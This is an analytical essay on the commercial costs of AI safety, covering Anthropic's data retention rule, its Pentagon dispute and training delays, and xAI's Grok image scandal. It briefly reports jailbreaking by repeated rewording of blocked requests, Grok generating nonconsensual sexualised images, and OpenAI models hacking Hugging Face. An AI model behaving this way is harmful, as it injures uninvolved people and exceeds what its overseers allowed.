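The best-documented case of a safety measure putting customers off is a rule about storing data. Some businesses have contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their prompts or Claude's answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models, keeping this material for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. It did so to catch attacks that show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

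Many businesses declined to use one of these models, Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them without breaking privacy rules. In August, OpenAI promised approved business customers that it would not keep their data, even when they used its best models.

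Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had warned in a risk report that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it. The prospectus also acknowledges that the rule may have sent customers elsewhere.

The company relented within three months. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 without any storage while it built a replacement, and released an early version in late November. Customers still have to keep the material for 30 days, but on their own cloud service and with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans it for signs of an attack. If the software finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Metz reports that Anthropic cannot see the data behind the alert.

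Anthropic has not yet shown that the new system catches as many attacks as the old rule did. If it does, Anthropic has achieved nearly the same safety with much less burden on customers. In the meantime, competition reduced protection against misuse, because eligible customers used the models without the safeguard for some weeks.

The rule also applied to every use of the model. A company with a zero-storage contract that used Fable 5 only to review legal documents had to let Anthropic store those documents, although a document reviewer is of little use to a hacker. A limited-purpose product built on a general model can therefore bear part of the burden of preventing misuse that the product itself would never allow.

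Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the rule cost. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but thezvi also attributes this to several Claude models that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* explains that the company exempted the latest version of its Opus model. Some customers who avoided Fable 5 may therefore have stayed with Anthropic.

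Anthropic could estimate the loss from its own records. Suppose customers with zero-storage contracts spent 20% more in the quarter after the rule began, while similar customers without such contracts spent 50% more. If the two groups' spending had been growing at the same rate before, the difference of 30 percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of how much the rule reduced spending growth among the customers it affected.

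### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that Amodei said in February 2026 that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in work for the department.

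A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). But in September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government provided less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing all of those sales would have little effect on the company. Anthropic had more reason to worry about private customers. It warns in its prospectus that some may delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it "may experience material revenue losses".

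In March, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. Anthropic was asking the court for urgent protection, so it had a strong reason to stress the harm. It went on to take in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $4.6 billion in all of 2025. It may still have earned billions less than it otherwise would have, but the loss would be hard to see in revenue growing this fast.

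The refusal also won Anthropic some users. The day after the president's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Downloads are better evidence than survey answers that some people reward a company for setting limits. However, the app is free to download, and many of these people may have been reacting to the president or to the publicity.

A second clash with the government was over safeguards that may have been too weak. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch off both models for every customer, according to a company statement in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. In Stratechery's view, someone had got past the safeguards shortly after the models were released, though the exact sequence of events is unclear. The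 government later lifted the restrictions. If Stratechery is right, stronger safeguards might have prevented Anthropic from losing sales of its best models, whereas in February the company suffered for having limits at all.

Anthropic also warns that its opinions could bring "political backlash" and enforcement that similar rivals might escape (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These risks come from campaigning for safety laws rather than from making a model safe, so a company that built the same safeguards and stayed out of politics might avoid most of them.

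### Delays that Anthropic chose

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced further limits in the essay that also discusses recruits. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research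 meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and research on safety and security is exempt.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay equals half the lead of a company that is three months ahead.

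Tech Trenches is sceptical because no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and because Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. The disclosure is good evidence that the delay was real, though not that it was costly. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

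Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, adding more than $70 billion to its value. The increase is not a reliable measure of how much investors valued the delay, because they had known about a delay for a month and a widely used share index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is plausible, though a chief executive may exaggerate his company's sacrifices. When customers pay most for the best model, a developer that starts training later usually loses something. The six-week delay is a form of what Leike calls an alignment tax, and it is evidence against the claim that safety costs nothing.

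These disclosures don't show that safety reduces profit in the long run. A thief who copied the model's weights could use it without paying Anthropic, so part of the delay went to protecting the company's own property. Accidents also cause delays. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI paused some training earlier in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Six weeks of preparation saves time if it prevents a longer stoppage. Anthropic might also have avoided the delay by starting its security work sooner, in which case the delay came from poor planning rather than an unavoidable trade-off between safety and profit.

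Anthropic's six-week delay may gain the public much less than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. Other developers keep working during that time, and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. This fits Gan's model, in which a developer that slows down alone reduces the risk far less than a rule that applies to every developer.

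Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, which helps to explain why shareholders might not pay for more safety. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model causes $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. But the owners of a company worth $1.1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so their expected loss is at most $1.1 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth the money for society, but it would cost the owners more than it saved them.

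### xAI after the image scandal

If customers and governments reliably rewarded safety, a developer with weak safeguards should suffer for it. Elon Musk's company xAI is a test case. In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Most of the people pictured had not asked for the images, so the harm was largely an externality.

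xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and the Philippines soon did too. These countries have more than 400 million people between them. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards.

California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations in January. The European law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and the British law up to 10%. Penalties of that size could easily make weak safeguards unprofitable, but investigations take a long time. In the first weeks, xAI lost only access to a few markets.

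The scandal did not visibly reduce Grok's use in the United States. The data firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% the following January, the month of the scandal. Its share grew by 3.8 percentage points that month, compared with an average of about 1.1 a month in 2025. Grok might have grown even faster without the bad publicity, or the image tool may itself have attracted users.

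The effect on revenue is harder to trace because xAI's income included X's advertising and subscriptions, and xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February. Investors did not seem alarmed. xAI announced in early January that it had raised $20 billion, although it had probably agreed most of the terms before the scandal grew. The merger then valued xAI at $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

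Fewer restrictions were a selling point for the Defense Department, which announced in the middle of the scandal that it would bring Grok into its networks. In February, while the department was threatening Anthropic over its restrictions, xAI agreed to let the department use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose.

The Grok scandal is good evidence that a serious failure to prevent misuse need not drive users away when the victims are other people. But one scandal at one company doesn't show that weak safeguards are profitable. The fines may yet be large, and business customers, who say they care about trust, may have avoided Grok without saying so publicly.

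### Why Anthropic's success does not show that safety sells

Anthropic is known for safety and has grown very quickly. According to The Indian Express, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. Anthropic's reputation and growth are also consistent with safety having played no part in that growth, so they don't show that safety caused it.

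A company's safety and its commercial success could have a common cause. Excellent researchers may build both better models and better safeguards, and customers may come only for the models. Commercial success can also fund safety. Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, could afford a six-week delay that might ruin a smaller company.

The timing also suggests that safety alone does not explain Anthropic's growth. The company has called itself a safety company since 2021, when it had no sales. Its revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, without a comparable increase in its commitment to safety. Its models did become much better at writing software, which many of its customers pay for. Safety could still have helped if buyers require a minimum level of it before they compare performance, but a reputation for safety would then have been worth little until the models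 also performed well.

Anthropic gives investors another explanation. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude push for it at work. Some of them may have downloaded it because of the Pentagon dispute, so the refusal could have led to business sales months later. No published figures track customers from those downloads to business sales.

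Safety may also help sales by attracting staff. If talented people join Anthropic because they approve of how it works, and then build a better model, safety has contributed to sales even if no customer cares about it. This benefit depends on how many good researchers want to work on safety and how few companies offer them the chance. If every developer adopted the same practices, none would have this advantage in hiring.

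Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic reports that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX owns the company that makes Grok, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Anthropic's best models because of a safety rule. If these are the two customers, neither seems to buy Claude mainly because Anthropic is cautious.
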